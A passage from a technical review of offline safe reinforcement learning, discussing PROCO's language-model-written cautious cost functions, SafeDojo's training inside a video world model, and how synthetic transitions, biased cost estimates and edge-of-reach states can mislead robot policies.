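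Imitating the safe recordings doesn't solve this. Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium datasets and trained policies to copy what was left. All 17 policies were unsafe. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) uses an imitation policy of this kind to keep a second policy close to safe data, but acknowledges that the imitation policy may leave the safe states. Recordings without accidents contain no examples of what happens when the operator acts differently.

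### States from which it is too late

Some of the recorded states may already be infeasible, like that of the ball at top speed one step before the line. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

to stop. At 6 metres from a wall, it has broken no rule, but even with full braking it will hit the wall about three quarters of a second later, at 6.3 metres per second. At 7 metres per second, the same car could stop in 4.9 metres, so the same position would be feasible. If a supervisor steps in at 6 metres and prevents the crash, the recording ends in a state labelled safe.

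*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such states "irrecoverable" and gives a similar example with a pedestrian. It points out that a program doesn't need to look far ahead to recognise these states. For a car, looking ahead by the time it takes to stop is enough.

A *feasibility critic* estimates whether a violation is still avoidable. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, train one as part of an offline method called FISOR. They use a function h(s) that is positive if state s violates the constraint and zero or negative if it doesn't. The critic estimates

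V(s) = the smallest, over all policies, of the largest h on the path from s

At least one policy can avoid every violation from s if and only if V(s) is zero or negative. An ordinary cost critic adds up costs that are never negative, so it must output exactly 0 for a feasible state, which a neural network rarely does. Feasibility values can be negative as well as positive, so a small error is less likely to misclassify a state.

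The target for training the critic is

(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V(s′)}

Suppose h is −1 in safe states and 1 in unsafe ones, and γ is 0.99. One step before an unavoidable violation, the value is 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 1 = 0.98. At k steps before it, the value is −1 + 2 × 0.99ᵏ. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the car is eight steps from the wall and its state has a value of 0.85, so the critic marks that state as infeasible.

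V(s) should reflect the safest action available in s. FISOR estimates it without evaluating unrecorded actions by reversing the expectile regression that GAS uses, so that low estimates count more than high ones. The policy then maximises reward in feasible states, using only actions that keep the agent in them, and minimises violations in infeasible states.

This depends on having some violations in the data. Without any, h is −1 in every recorded state, so V is also −1 and every state seems feasible. On the 17 datasets without unsafe data, FISOR's policies broke the constraint on an average of 107 steps per episode.

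### PROCO's cost function

PROCO ("proactive cost generation"), the method that Xue and colleagues published in May 2026, simulates the missing violations. It has five steps:

1. A language model writes a deliberately cautious cost function from a verbal description of the constraint.
2. Several dynamics models learn from the safe recordings to predict the next state.
3. The program tries out actions in these models, starting from recorded states, and keeps only the simulated futures that contain a violation.
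4. A feasibility critic learns from these futures and from the recordings, relabelled with the cautious cost function.
5. An existing offline algorithm trains the policy on the recordings, with this critic as its measure of danger.

Unlike in OASIS, the synthetic data doesn't reach the policy or the reward critic.

The language model receives an explanation of each number in the robot's observations and a description of the constraint, and is told to treat near-violations as violations. In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. Its sensors report the distance to each kind of object in 16 directions. Given this information, the language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) wrote a short program that returns 1 if any hazard or pillar is too close.

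Earlier work also used language models to turn rules into costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) predicts costs from rules in ordinary language, without access to the true costs. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) handles rules about whole trajectories. It reduced violations but did not eliminate them. PROCO's cost function is ordinary code, so people can read it and test it automatically on data before training starts.

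Testing is important because language models are unreliable at this kind of work. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) found that the average reward function written by a language model fails, so an engineer has to generate several and pick the best. PROCO requires the cost function to flag every one of a set of at most 100 real unsafe transitions, and 10 to 30% of the safe recordings. If it fails either check, the language model gets the result and tries again, up to ten times.

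For the box-pushing task, the first version flagged hazards within 0.3 metres and pillars within 0.45 metres, which covered only 2% of the safe data. The second version raised these distances to 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

The unsafe transitions can also expose faults that are hard to see in the code. A walking robot had a speed limit of 2.34. The cost depended on its speed during each step, but the observations gave only its speed at the end of the step. A cost function with a 5% safety margin missed two of the 100 violations, and with a 10% margin it missed one. The language model then raised the margin to 15%.

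An alternative is to add a second safeguard alongside the generated function. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) used four functions written by a language model to define safe lane keeping, and the car stayed safe with all of them. A separate controller enforced safety in that system, but PROCO's policy has no such controller.

### Simulating the step into danger

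PROCO trains seven dynamics models on the safe data and keeps the five that best predict held-out recordings. In each round of simulation, the program picks 50,000 recorded states, adds a little noise to the policy's action in each, and uses a randomly chosen model to predict the next state. It does this ten times per round. Each simulated future is one step long by default. A transition counts as unsafe if the cost function flags the next state predicted by *any* of the five models.

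The critic's target for simulated transitions also uses the worst prediction:

(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), maxᵢ V(s′ᵢ)}

where s′ᵢ is the next state that model i predicts. If four models predict a value of −0.9 and the fifth predicts 0.6, the target uses 0.6. Thomas and colleagues also based their proof on the worst prediction, but in their experiments the average worked better. They suspect the worst case was too cautious and discouraged exploration. An offline learner doesn't explore, so only the first concern applies to PROCO.

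A single simulated step can reach the danger zone only from states next to it. Training on the recordings spreads the warning to earlier states, because each recorded state's value depends on the value of the state that follows. A state can still count as feasible when one simulated action from it leads into the danger zone. The reversed expectile regression gives more weight to safer actions, so a recorded action that avoids the danger can keep the state's value below zero.

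The cautious cost function brings the violation closer in time to the states that lead to it. If it flags everything within 3 metres of the wall, the car at 6 metres enters the flagged zone after about a third of a second of full braking, rather than hitting the wall after three quarters of a second. The drawback is that parking 2 metres from the wall now counts as a violation.

### What Xue and colleagues proved

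The first theorem is that, under two assumptions, the critic gives every infeasible state a positive value. First, every infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed horizon of H* steps, whatever the robot does. Second, the ensemble is *calibrated*, meaning that for every state and action, at least one model predicts the true next state.

The proof follows every model's prediction at every step, which with five models gives 5 raised to the power H* possible futures. One of them is the real future, so it contains a violation. Since the critic uses the worst prediction, the value is at least

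h_min + γ^H* · (h_max − h_min)

where h_min and h_max are the values of h in safe and unsafe states. This is positive if γ is close enough to 1. In the car example, with H* equal to 8, any γ above 0.917 is enough.

A calibrated ensemble is a very strong assumption. Five neural networks will almost never predict a continuous state exactly. They also share the same safe training data, so if no recording contains a skid, all five may predict that the car grips the road. Xue and colleagues accept that the assumption rarely holds, and prove a second theorem that allows for error. For an infeasible state, it gives

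Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − γᵗ) · h_min + γᵗ · E[h(sₜ)] − γᵗ · t · K · δ

Here Q(s, a) is the critic's value for taking action a in state s, and t is the step within the horizon at which the expected violation is greatest. δ limits the models' error per step, and K limits how much an error in the predicted states can change the expected h. The last term grows with the number of steps to the violation. If h is −1 or 1, γ = 0.99, K = 2, δ = 0.05 and the violation is certain at step t, the bound is 0.76 for a violation two steps away. For one ten steps away it is −0.10, which is too low to guarantee that the critic recognises the danger. This is the formal argument for a cautious cost function, which flags a violation at an earlier step.

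The second theorem is flawed because it defines δ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Errors add up to t × δ only if δ limits the total variation distance, which can be much larger. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.02 but a total variation distance of 0.1. Correcting this weakens the bound, although the error still grows with the number of steps.

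### Safer policies that earn much less

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 12 navigation tasks and five running tasks with speed limits. They removed the unsafe data from the benchmark's recordings, except for the 100 transitions per task used to check the cost function. They then added PROCO to FISOR and two other offline methods, LSPC and CAPS. The table gives the average normalised reward and cost, followed by the number of tasks on which the policy was safe.

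| Base method | Without PROCO | Safe tasks | With PROCO | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

The formal cost limit is zero, but the score is the number of unsafe steps per episode divided by 10, and any score up to 1 counts as safe. FISOR with PROCO counts as safe with a score of 0.6, which means it still averages six unsafe steps per episode.

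The paper claims an improvement of "over 400%" in safety. With CAPS, the normalised cost fell from 4.96 to 0.69, and the paper reports this drop of 4.27 as 427%. Relative to the original cost, the reductions are still large, at 86% with CAPS, 94% with FISOR and 79% with LSPC.

The loss of reward is also large. FISOR lost almost three quarters of its reward, and on some button-pressing tasks the safe policies earned about as little as the worst recording in the data. Excessive caution doesn't explain all of this loss, because some of the reward could only be earned by breaking the constraint.

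Under a third theorem, adding PROCO never turns a recorded state's value from positive to negative, and never lowers a value that was already zero or negative, however wrong the dynamics models are. Xue and colleagues conclude that PROCO can't make a policy less safe by underestimating danger. But the theorem covers the critic's estimates, not the policy's behaviour, and its proof treats expectile regression as if it computed a quantile. On the walking robot's speed-limit task, adding PROCO raised the normalised cost from 0.39 to 2.83 with CAPS and from 0.00 to 2.08 with LSPC.

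### Which parts of PROCO matter

Tests with FISOR as the base method show what each part contributes.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No simulated transitions, only relabelled recordings | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Recordings not relabelled | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No noise added to simulated actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| No instruction to be cautious | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No checks on the cost function | 0.15 | 1.45 |
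| Simulated data also trains the reward critic and the policy | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Most of the improvement doesn't need synthetic data. Relabelling the recordings with the cautious cost function cuts the cost from FISOR's 10.70 to 1.27. The simulated violations bring it down to 0.60 and raise the number of safe tasks from 7 to 15. The last row supports the decision to keep simulated data away from the policy and the reward critic, since using it there removed most of the remaining reward and hardly changed safety.

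Longer simulations raised the average cost, as the second theorem would suggest, from 0.60 with one simulated step to 0.87 with two and 4.41 with five. The harm at five steps was limited to the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, and the running tasks all stayed safe. The choice of language model also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as o4-mini, but DeepSeek R1's cost functions led to an average cost of 0.97.

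Xue and colleagues checked PROCO's feasibility critic directly by comparing it with the critic from a version of FISOR trained on many unsafe samples. PROCO's critic almost never classified a state as feasible when FISOR's classified it as infeasible. Its mistakes were mainly too cautious, which fits the low rewards.

PROCO also helped when the data contained some violations. With a tenth of the original unsafe data restored, FISOR's cost was still about 7 and PROCO's was about 0.75, regardless of which tenth was used. With all of it restored, PROCO was safer but FISOR achieved higher reward.

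Adding PROCO's simulated data to BCQ-Lag cut its cost from 8.66 to 3.08, but the policy was safe on only two tasks. Simulated violations therefore seem to work best with methods built around a feasibility critic.

The tests don't show how well PROCO works without any unsafe transitions. The version without checks drops both the 100 unsafe transitions and the test on safe data, so it doesn't show the effect of dropping only the unsafe transitions. PROCO also needs a constraint that a program can compute from the robot's observations, which rules out many tasks based on camera images. The language model is optional, because an engineer could write the cost function and adjust it with the same checks.

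### Can a model trained on successes predict a failure?

PROCO's dynamics models only have to predict the approach to danger, because the cautious cost function flags a state before contact. Predicting the contact itself is harder, especially for *world models* that generate video predicting the results of a robot's actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) notes that robot datasets consist mostly of successes and describes synthesizing realistic failures as an open problem.

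The resulting bias is large. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested video models on 484 simulated robot actions altered to fail. A model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted success-like outcomes for 80% of them. Fine-tuning on other verified failures lowered the rate to 30–43%. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that when a robot's attempt at contact failed, existing models barely beat a predictor that assumes nothing moves.

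The kind of failure in the training data matters too. In "World Models Dream of Success", a model trained on failures made by altering the actions of successful demonstrations separated good outcomes from bad ones about nine times as widely as one trained on the same number of the robot's own failures. This makes sense, because a success and a failure from the same starting point differ only in what the robot did. *WorldGuide* (2026) combines simulated disturbances, which produce crude errors, with failures of partly trained policies, which tend to be near misses.

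These methods collect failures by carrying out actions in a simulator or on a robot. None of them shows that a video model can learn what a collision looks like from safe recordings alone.

### SafeDojo: practising inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026), published in June 2026, trains *vision-language-action* policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The policy practises inside a video world model, so it can make mistakes without damaging anything. SafeDojo's world model is a large video generator, Wan 2.2, fine-tuned to predict what the camera will see during the next eight control steps. Two further networks judge the results:

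- A success classifier looks at each predicted frame and estimates whether the robot has completed the task.
- A safety network takes the current scene and the next eight planned actions, and estimates the probability that the robot hits an obstacle on each step.

The reward of an imagined trajectory is its average success score. Its cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, because averaging over every step would hide short collisions. If the robot touches an obstacle for eight of 240 steps, a plain average gives a cost of 0.03, while averaging the 16 riskiest steps gives 0.5.

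The policy generates 16 trajectories from the same starting scene, and SafeDojo compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / spread − η × (cost − mean cost) / spread

where each spread is the standard deviation within the group. The policy then becomes more likely to repeat actions from trajectories with a positive advantage. The weight η adjusts to keep the average cost within a budget, here 0.2, as λ does in BCQ-Lag.

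SafeDojo gets its violations from a simulator rather than generating them from safe data. For each group of four tasks, the world model and the safety network learn from 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of which contain collisions. The real robot contributes only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. This approach is possible only if someone can build a simulator with realistic collisions.

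The main test has 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target object. The table gives percentages of episodes, and the last column averages the paper's results for individual tasks.

| Method | Task completed | Completed without collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free demonstrations | 52.1 | 39.0 | 63.9 |
| AEGIS, a filter that corrects dangerous actions | 32.4 | 28.5 | 81.5 |
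| SafeVLA, trial and error in the simulator with a cost limit | 54.3 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| WMPO, practice in a world model without a cost limit | 60.6 | 44.9 | 64.4 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 72.8 |

SafeDojo had the highest rate of safe completion. But it avoided collisions only slightly more often than SafeVLA, so its advantage over that method comes mainly from completing more tasks. AEGIS avoided more collisions than either, but often left the task unfinished. When the obstacle was further from the target, in layouts that none of the methods had trained on, SafeDojo and SafeVLA had nearly equal safe completion rates, 49.6% and 49.5%. But SafeDojo went through far fewer unsafe trajectories in training, 750 against 4,282 for one SafeVLA policy.

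In tests on a single task, removing the safety network cut safe completion from 48% to 38%, which suggests that the network matters. The tests also show that training can be fragile, since safe completion was 58% when η started at 0.2 but only 38% when it started at 0.1 and 26% when it started at 0.6.

Judging reward and cost from predicted future states alone gave a safe completion rate of only 36%. Judging them from the current scene and the planned actions worked better, as one might expect if generated video tends to show success. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) warns that realistic images can conceal physical errors.

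A low predicted cost is also weak evidence of safety. SafeDojo's selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.10, half its budget, yet SafeDojo's policies collided in about 27% of episodes across the 16 tasks. The paper cautions that meeting the budget in the world model doesn't show that the policy meets the original constraint.

The method also worked on real robot arms. Five tasks, including stacking blocks and putting bread in a toaster, had a box in the robot's path, and each method had ten attempts at each task. SafeDojo completed 38 of its 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the box. SafeVLA completed 18 without touching it. WoVR, which also practises in a world model but has no cost limit, completed 33 attempts but touched the box in 22 of them. With so few attempts, the exact rates are uncertain, but the wide gap suggests that simulated collisions can teach a real robot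 to avoid obstacles, at least when the real tasks resemble the simulated ones.

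## How synthetic data misleads a policy

As SafeDojo's results showed, a policy can stay within its cost budget in a learned model and still collide with obstacles. This gap between predicted and real cost can have several causes. Some synthetic transitions are false. Even when the transitions are accurate, a policy can fail because it chooses among noisy estimates or heads for states where the simulated data stop. Other failures start earlier, in how the model learns from the recordings. A remedy for one cause may not fix the others.

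### One false step at the boundary

In the impossible Ball-Circle transition described earlier, one step of full braking at the line slows the ball from 3 metres per second to 1 and leaves it inside, with room to stop. A real ball decelerating at 5 metres per second squared needs six steps to stop and six more to return, so it spends about 12 steps out of bounds.

The false transition affects the cost critic, and then the policy, as follows:

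1. The critic's target is the cost label, 0, plus γ times the estimate for a slow ball inside the line, which is also about 0. The estimate for full braking at the line therefore drops toward 0, although the true value is about 12.
2. Another transition shows the ball one step earlier, approaching at full speed. This transition is accurate, and its cost label of 0 is correct. But its target includes the estimate from step 1, so the fast approach now seems to have no cost either.
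3. The same thing happens at each earlier step. The error shrinks only by the factor γ each time, so at γ = 0.99 more than 80% of it remains 20 steps before the line.
4. The policy chooses the fast approach, because it earns more reward at no predicted cost.

Accurate transitions from the same situation reduce the error. A critic that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets, so if half the transitions from the line are false, its estimate will be about 6. With λ at 0.5, crossing the line then counts as a loss of 3 units of reward instead of 6. A tempting dataset contains many real crossings, which help if the engineer mixes the recordings with the synthetic data, but a conservative dataset has few or none.

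A single wrong cost label does less damage, because it changes the total by at most 1, but a cost model tends to repeat the same mistake in the same place. Suppose it returns 0 for the first five centimetres beyond the line. Recorded balls cross this strip in less than a step, so the model still scores well on held-out recordings. A policy, however, can earn extra reward by running along the strip. Forty steps there would have a true cost of 40, twice the limit of 20, while the critic predicts no cost. Because the predicted cost is under the limit, the algorithm then lowers λ, and the policy takes more risk. A cost model's average error on the recordings is therefore a poor guide to its error along the path the policy ends up taking.

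Sometimes a generated state can't exist, like a ball inside a wall. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a learner relies on the values of such states. Its BorderWorld environment is a flat area with a goal and a border that the agent can't enter. In the training data, the action "west" moves the agent one place west almost everywhere, so a learned model may predict the same at the border. No real experience starts inside the border, so the critic's value there depends on its initial values and how it generalises. If that value is high, the agent may walk toward the border instead of the goal.

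Aminmansour and colleagues compared four ways of training on simulated transitions. The three that could update real states toward the values of simulated states failed when the model was imperfect. The fourth kept working because it ran the model backwards from real states, so it updated only toward the values of real states. The same pattern appeared in three classic benchmark tasks.

Even an untrained cost critic is a hazard. Neural networks usually start with outputs near 0, and since costs are never negative, 0 is the safest possible value. The critic may therefore rate an impossible state as perfectly safe if no transition ever corrects its estimate.

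Implausible synthetic states can sharply lower a policy's score, as a test in *HIPODE* (Lian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows. The method creates extra transitions by generating ten candidate next states for a recorded state, keeping the one with the highest estimated value, and filling in the action and reward with separate models. The test replaced the trained model of next states with random draws from the range of recorded states. On halfcheetah's medium-replay data, the score of TD3+BC fell from 43.3 without synthetic data to 0.6. It fell from 43.7 to 27.3 on the medium data and from 98.0 to 58.2 on the medium-expert data. Synthetic transitions made up half of each training batch for the medium-replay data but only 20% and 15% for the other two, which may explain why the medium-replay result was so much worse.

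The generator in this test still discarded the four fifths of its transitions that agreed least with a dynamics model. This filtering was not enough, presumably because the batch was so bad that even the transitions it kept were poor.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

A critic can mislead a policy even if its errors average out to zero. Suppose ten actions have the same true cost, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten is too low by about 1.54σ on average. This bias grows with the number of actions, from 0.85σ with three to 2.04σ with thirty. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem, which affects anyone who chooses the option with the best uncertain estimate and accepts that estimate without adjusting it. Filtering has a similar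 effect. If a program keeps the fifth of a large batch with the lowest estimated costs, those estimates are too low by 1.40σ on average.

Such a bias matters more for cost than for reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on offline safe learning, points out that reward estimates only need to put the actions in the right order. Suppose the errors in the estimated cost of an episode have a standard deviation of 3, and the cost limit κ is 20. The lowest of ten estimates is about 4.6 too low. A controller that holds that estimate at 20 lets the real cost settle at about 24.6, a normalised cost of 1.23.

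Most policies don't minimise cost alone. BCQ-Lag's policy, for example, favours actions with a high value of reward − λ × cost. If ten actions are equally good, and the reward and cost estimates have independent errors with standard deviations σᵣ and σ_c, the cost of the chosen action is too low by an average of

1.54 · λσ_c² / √(σᵣ² + λ²σ_c²)

At λ = 0, cost doesn't affect the choice of action, so there is no bias. If both errors have the same standard deviation σ, the bias is 1.09σ at λ = 1 and 1.51σ at λ = 5. When the algorithm raises λ to reduce cost, it also makes the cost estimate for the chosen action less trustworthy.

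The critic then learns from these biased choices, because its target includes the estimate for the action chosen in the next state. If the choice lowered every such estimate by an average of b, the total bias over a long episode would grow toward γb / (1 − γ), or 99b at γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the same bias recurs at every step.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) measures this kind of underestimation for cost by comparing estimated costs with true ones in two standard algorithms, CPO and the PID Lagrangian method from which BCQ-Lag takes its controller. It reports that the critics underestimated cost, particularly when the policy was violating the constraint, and that underestimates in high-cost regions led to violations. The agents learned by trial and error, without synthetic data.

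Synthetic data often add a round of selection before the policy makes its own choice. HIPODE keeps the best of ten next states, FaST keeps the best of ten actions, and the policy then chooses based on what is left. If the critics behind both choices learned from the same recordings, they probably share many errors, so the second choice is unlikely to correct the first. FaST's failures on mixtures of expert and mediocre data show how badly a poor estimate can distort the policy's training data.

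### Where the simulated data stop

The next failure can happen even if the simulated transitions contain no errors. Many offline methods start from a recorded state, let the current policy act in a dynamics model for a few steps, and train on the result. These simulated sequences, called *rollouts*, are short because the model's errors accumulate. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that stopping rollouts early also causes a problem.

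They call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner. Suppose the recorded positions of a robot lie between 0 and 10 metres, the robot can move at most 1 metre per step, and rollouts last five steps. It can then reach 14.5 metres only on the fifth step. Training goes wrong as follows:

1. A rollout ends at 14.5 metres. This position enters the data as a next state, but never as a state in which the robot takes an action.
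2. The critic uses its estimate for 14.5 metres in the target for the position before it.
3. No transition starts at 14.5 metres, so no update ever corrects that estimate directly.
4. If the estimate is too high, it raises the values of the earlier positions. The same network estimates all these values, so raising the earlier ones tends to push up the estimate for 14.5 metres as well.
5. The policy heads for 14.5 metres, more rollouts end there, and the values keep growing.

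Simulating more rollouts doesn't help, because each one stops before the robot can try anything from that position. This is in effect the problem of unrecorded actions again, except that here the data contains no actions at all for some states.

To separate this problem from model error, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics model with the simulator and changed nothing else. They used MOBILE, a leading method that subtracts a penalty wherever its dynamics models are uncertain. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty became zero. The table gives the scores with learned dynamics, then with perfect dynamics.

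| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 74.6 / 72.2 | 71.7 / 72.2 | 108.2 / 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 / 17.2 | 103.9 / 71.5 | 112.6 / 6.1 |
| Walker | 87.7 / 7.2 | 89.9 / 7.9 | 115.2 / 7.7 |

With perfect dynamics, the average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Other methods that penalise uncertainty would do no better, because without their penalties they reduce to the same procedure. RAVL, which Sims and colleagues designed to correct the critic's values instead, averaged 96.0 with the same dynamics.

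They also ruled out exaggerated rewards as the explanation. With a learned model and no penalty, the value estimates on the walker's medium-expert data rose above 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ on every step, but the model's rewards averaged 3.96, the same as in the real simulator.

The most direct evidence comes from a toy task in which a point moves around a plane. The dynamics were perfect, and the only unusual feature was that rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to move toward states and actions it had not tried. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of the reward. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values only at the edge-of-reach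 states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

If the diagnosis is right, uncertainty penalties have worked partly by accident. Dynamics models are usually less certain far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. In three datasets, the correlation between one such penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics was between 0.27 and 0.49, so the overlap is only partial. Sims and colleagues also acknowledge that the dynamics in these benchmarks are easy to learn. In harder tasks, model errors could matter as much as edge-of-reach states, or more.

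For other generators, the risk depends on whether the final states also appear as states where other transitions start. SynthER's single transitions follow the recorded distribution, in which most next states resemble the start of some other transition. But OASIS steers its stretches toward unusual behaviour, and a stretch may end in a state that no other stretch passes through. Only one in 31 of its transitions ends a stretch, but in the toy task an even smaller share of states was enough to ruin the policy. BCQ-Lag offers limited protection because it keeps actions close to those recorded in similar states, and the end of a stretch may have no similar state in the data.

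Under a cost limit, a policy that seeks low cost could push the uncorrected estimates down instead of up. If the critic's output can fall below zero, moving toward the edge would appear to restore some of the cost budget. Cutting the estimates off at zero would keep them from falling without limit, but the edge would then appear completely safe.

### Faults in training the model

Many of these offline algorithms are based on Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a 2019 method. MBPO itself learns online, so the agent keeps collecting real transitions, but by default 95% of each training batch is synthetic. An ensemble of neural networks generates the synthetic data by predicting the next state and the reward. Without these data, MBPO becomes Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, so comparing the two shows what the synthetic data contribute.

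*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compares MBPO with SAC on two collections of simulated robot tasks. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, MBPO matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine and has similar robots, MBPO did no better than a random policy in seven of fifteen tasks (the count in their later paper; the original text gives six). SAC learned those tasks.

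In two of the failures, where a hopper and a humanoid had to stand up, returns fell as the share of synthetic data rose, and for the humanoid even a small share did severe damage. None of 174 combinations of settings solved the problem. With a perfect model, MBPO learned where it had previously failed, but it still did not beat SAC in four of the six tasks tested. DreamerV3 also trains on imagined data but does well on the same suite, so this kind of training does not always fail.

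A year later, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced much of the failure to two ordinary choices in how MBPO trains its model.

The first problem is scale. Each network predicts the state and reward as one list of numbers, and large numbers can dominate the training loss. With squared errors, for example, a 10% error in a number of size 10 adds 1 to the loss, while a 10% error in a reward of 0.5 adds only 0.0025. Training then does little to improve the reward predictions. In the humanoid standing task, the predicted rewards clustered near zero although the real ones were much higher. Since most of the training data were synthetic, the critic's values collapsed too, and the policy didn't improve.

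The second choice is to predict the change in the state, s′ − s, instead of the next state s′. This is common and usually sensible, because most parts of a state change little from one step to the next. But in the humanoid task it made the model's predictions much more uncertain, and predicting s′ directly reduced the uncertainty.

The repair rescales the states and rewards to a similar range and has the model predict the next state directly. Rescaling alone improved results slightly across the seven failed tasks, and direct prediction alone had almost no effect. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC in five of the seven and kept its good results on OpenAI Gym.

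The other two tasks involve the hopper, whose state includes a contact sensor whose reading changes abruptly when the foot touches the ground. The networks model each number with a single bell curve, which fits abrupt changes poorly. With the sensor removed, the repaired method matched SAC at standing but not at hopping. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 may be hard to model for the same reason.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested two later methods based on MBPO that try to keep bad synthetic data away from the policy. M2AC keeps the half of the transitions on which the networks' predictions differ least, and lowers their rewards in proportion to the remaining difference. MACURA rejects every transition whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. On the humanoid standing task, both methods did no better than a random policy when they used the original model, but recovered when they used the repaired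 one.

A likely reason is that disagreement reveals only errors that differ between networks. If the same badly scaled loss leads all of them to predict a reward near zero, they agree and the filter accepts the transition. The test shows that a fault in the model can also make the filter unreliable, but it covers one task without exhaustive tuning, so it doesn't show that filters are useless.

The same fault would be harder to notice in a cost prediction. When the predicted reward collapses to zero, the policy plainly fails at its task, but if the predicted cost collapsed to zero, the policy would earn a high reward and appear to meet the cost limit. OASIS trains a separate cost model, which avoids direct competition between states and costs. Adding the cost to the numbers that SynthER or GTA generates would bring the risk back, unless the engineer rescales the numbers first.

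### Data from the learner's own policy

A dynamics model needs a source of actions. Lian and colleagues found that using the policy in training, the obvious choice, can do great harm. They trained TD3+BC on a mixture of recordings and transitions generated by running its current policy in a learned dynamics model. The table gives total scores over nine locomotion datasets.

| Training data for TD3+BC | Total score |
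|---|---|
| Recordings only | 634.3 |
| With data from its own policy | 171.0 |
| With data from its own policy, TD3+BC set close to pure imitation | 259.4 |
| With HIPODE's data, generated independently of the policy | 661.2 |

On the hopper's medium data, the score fell from 99.9 to 0.7. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the policy that made the recordings and the one that generates the new data. As the learner drifts from the recorded behaviour, it queries the dynamics model on actions unlike any in the recordings, then trains on the model's wrong predictions. The score fell less with near-imitation, which fits this explanation.

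Data from the learner's own policy sometimes helped. It slightly improved the scores on halfcheetah's medium and medium-replay datasets, and on recordings of random actions by the same robot it raised the score from 12.8 to 27.2, while HIPODE raised it only to 15.5. When the recorded behaviour is very poor, moving away from it may be worth some model error.

The comparison also changes several things at once. HIPODE discards transitions that disagree with a dynamics model and favours next states with high estimated values, while the data from the learner's own policy had neither safeguard. Edge-of-reach states may also have contributed. In Jackson and colleagues' experiments, steering a diffusion model toward the learner's policy raised scores, but their method kept the trajectories close to recorded behaviour. So the problem is probably distance from recorded behaviour rather than the use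 of the learner's policy itself.

Even accurate data can lower a policy's score. In another test, Lian and colleagues took the extra transitions from the real simulator, so they were free of model error. When transitions from moderately noisy versions of the recorded behaviour were added to halfcheetah's medium-replay data, the score of conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that lowers its estimates for unrecorded actions, fell from 42.5 to 1.8. TD3+BC's score rose from 43.3 to 44.3 with the same transitions. Transitions from a well-trained policy helped both algorithms. Checking a dataset's physics may therefore not be enough to show that it suits a given algorithm.

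### Which failures have been tested with cost

Of these failures, only the underestimation that comes from choosing low estimates has been measured directly with cost, and that was in online learning. PROCO gives indirect evidence of harm from errors in simulated transitions. Its policies became less safe with longer simulations, but the longer simulations also changed which states the critic learned from. The false braking step and the misread strip are worked examples, not experiments.

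The experiments on impossible states, edge-of-reach states, MBPO's training faults and data from the learner's own policy measured only reward. Sims and colleagues' test would be simple to repeat with a cost limit. A researcher would replace the learned dynamics in an offline safe method with the simulator, then compare predicted with real cost during training. If the real cost rose while the predicted cost stayed below κ, errors in the dynamics could not be the cause.

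## Checking synthetic data and limiting its influence

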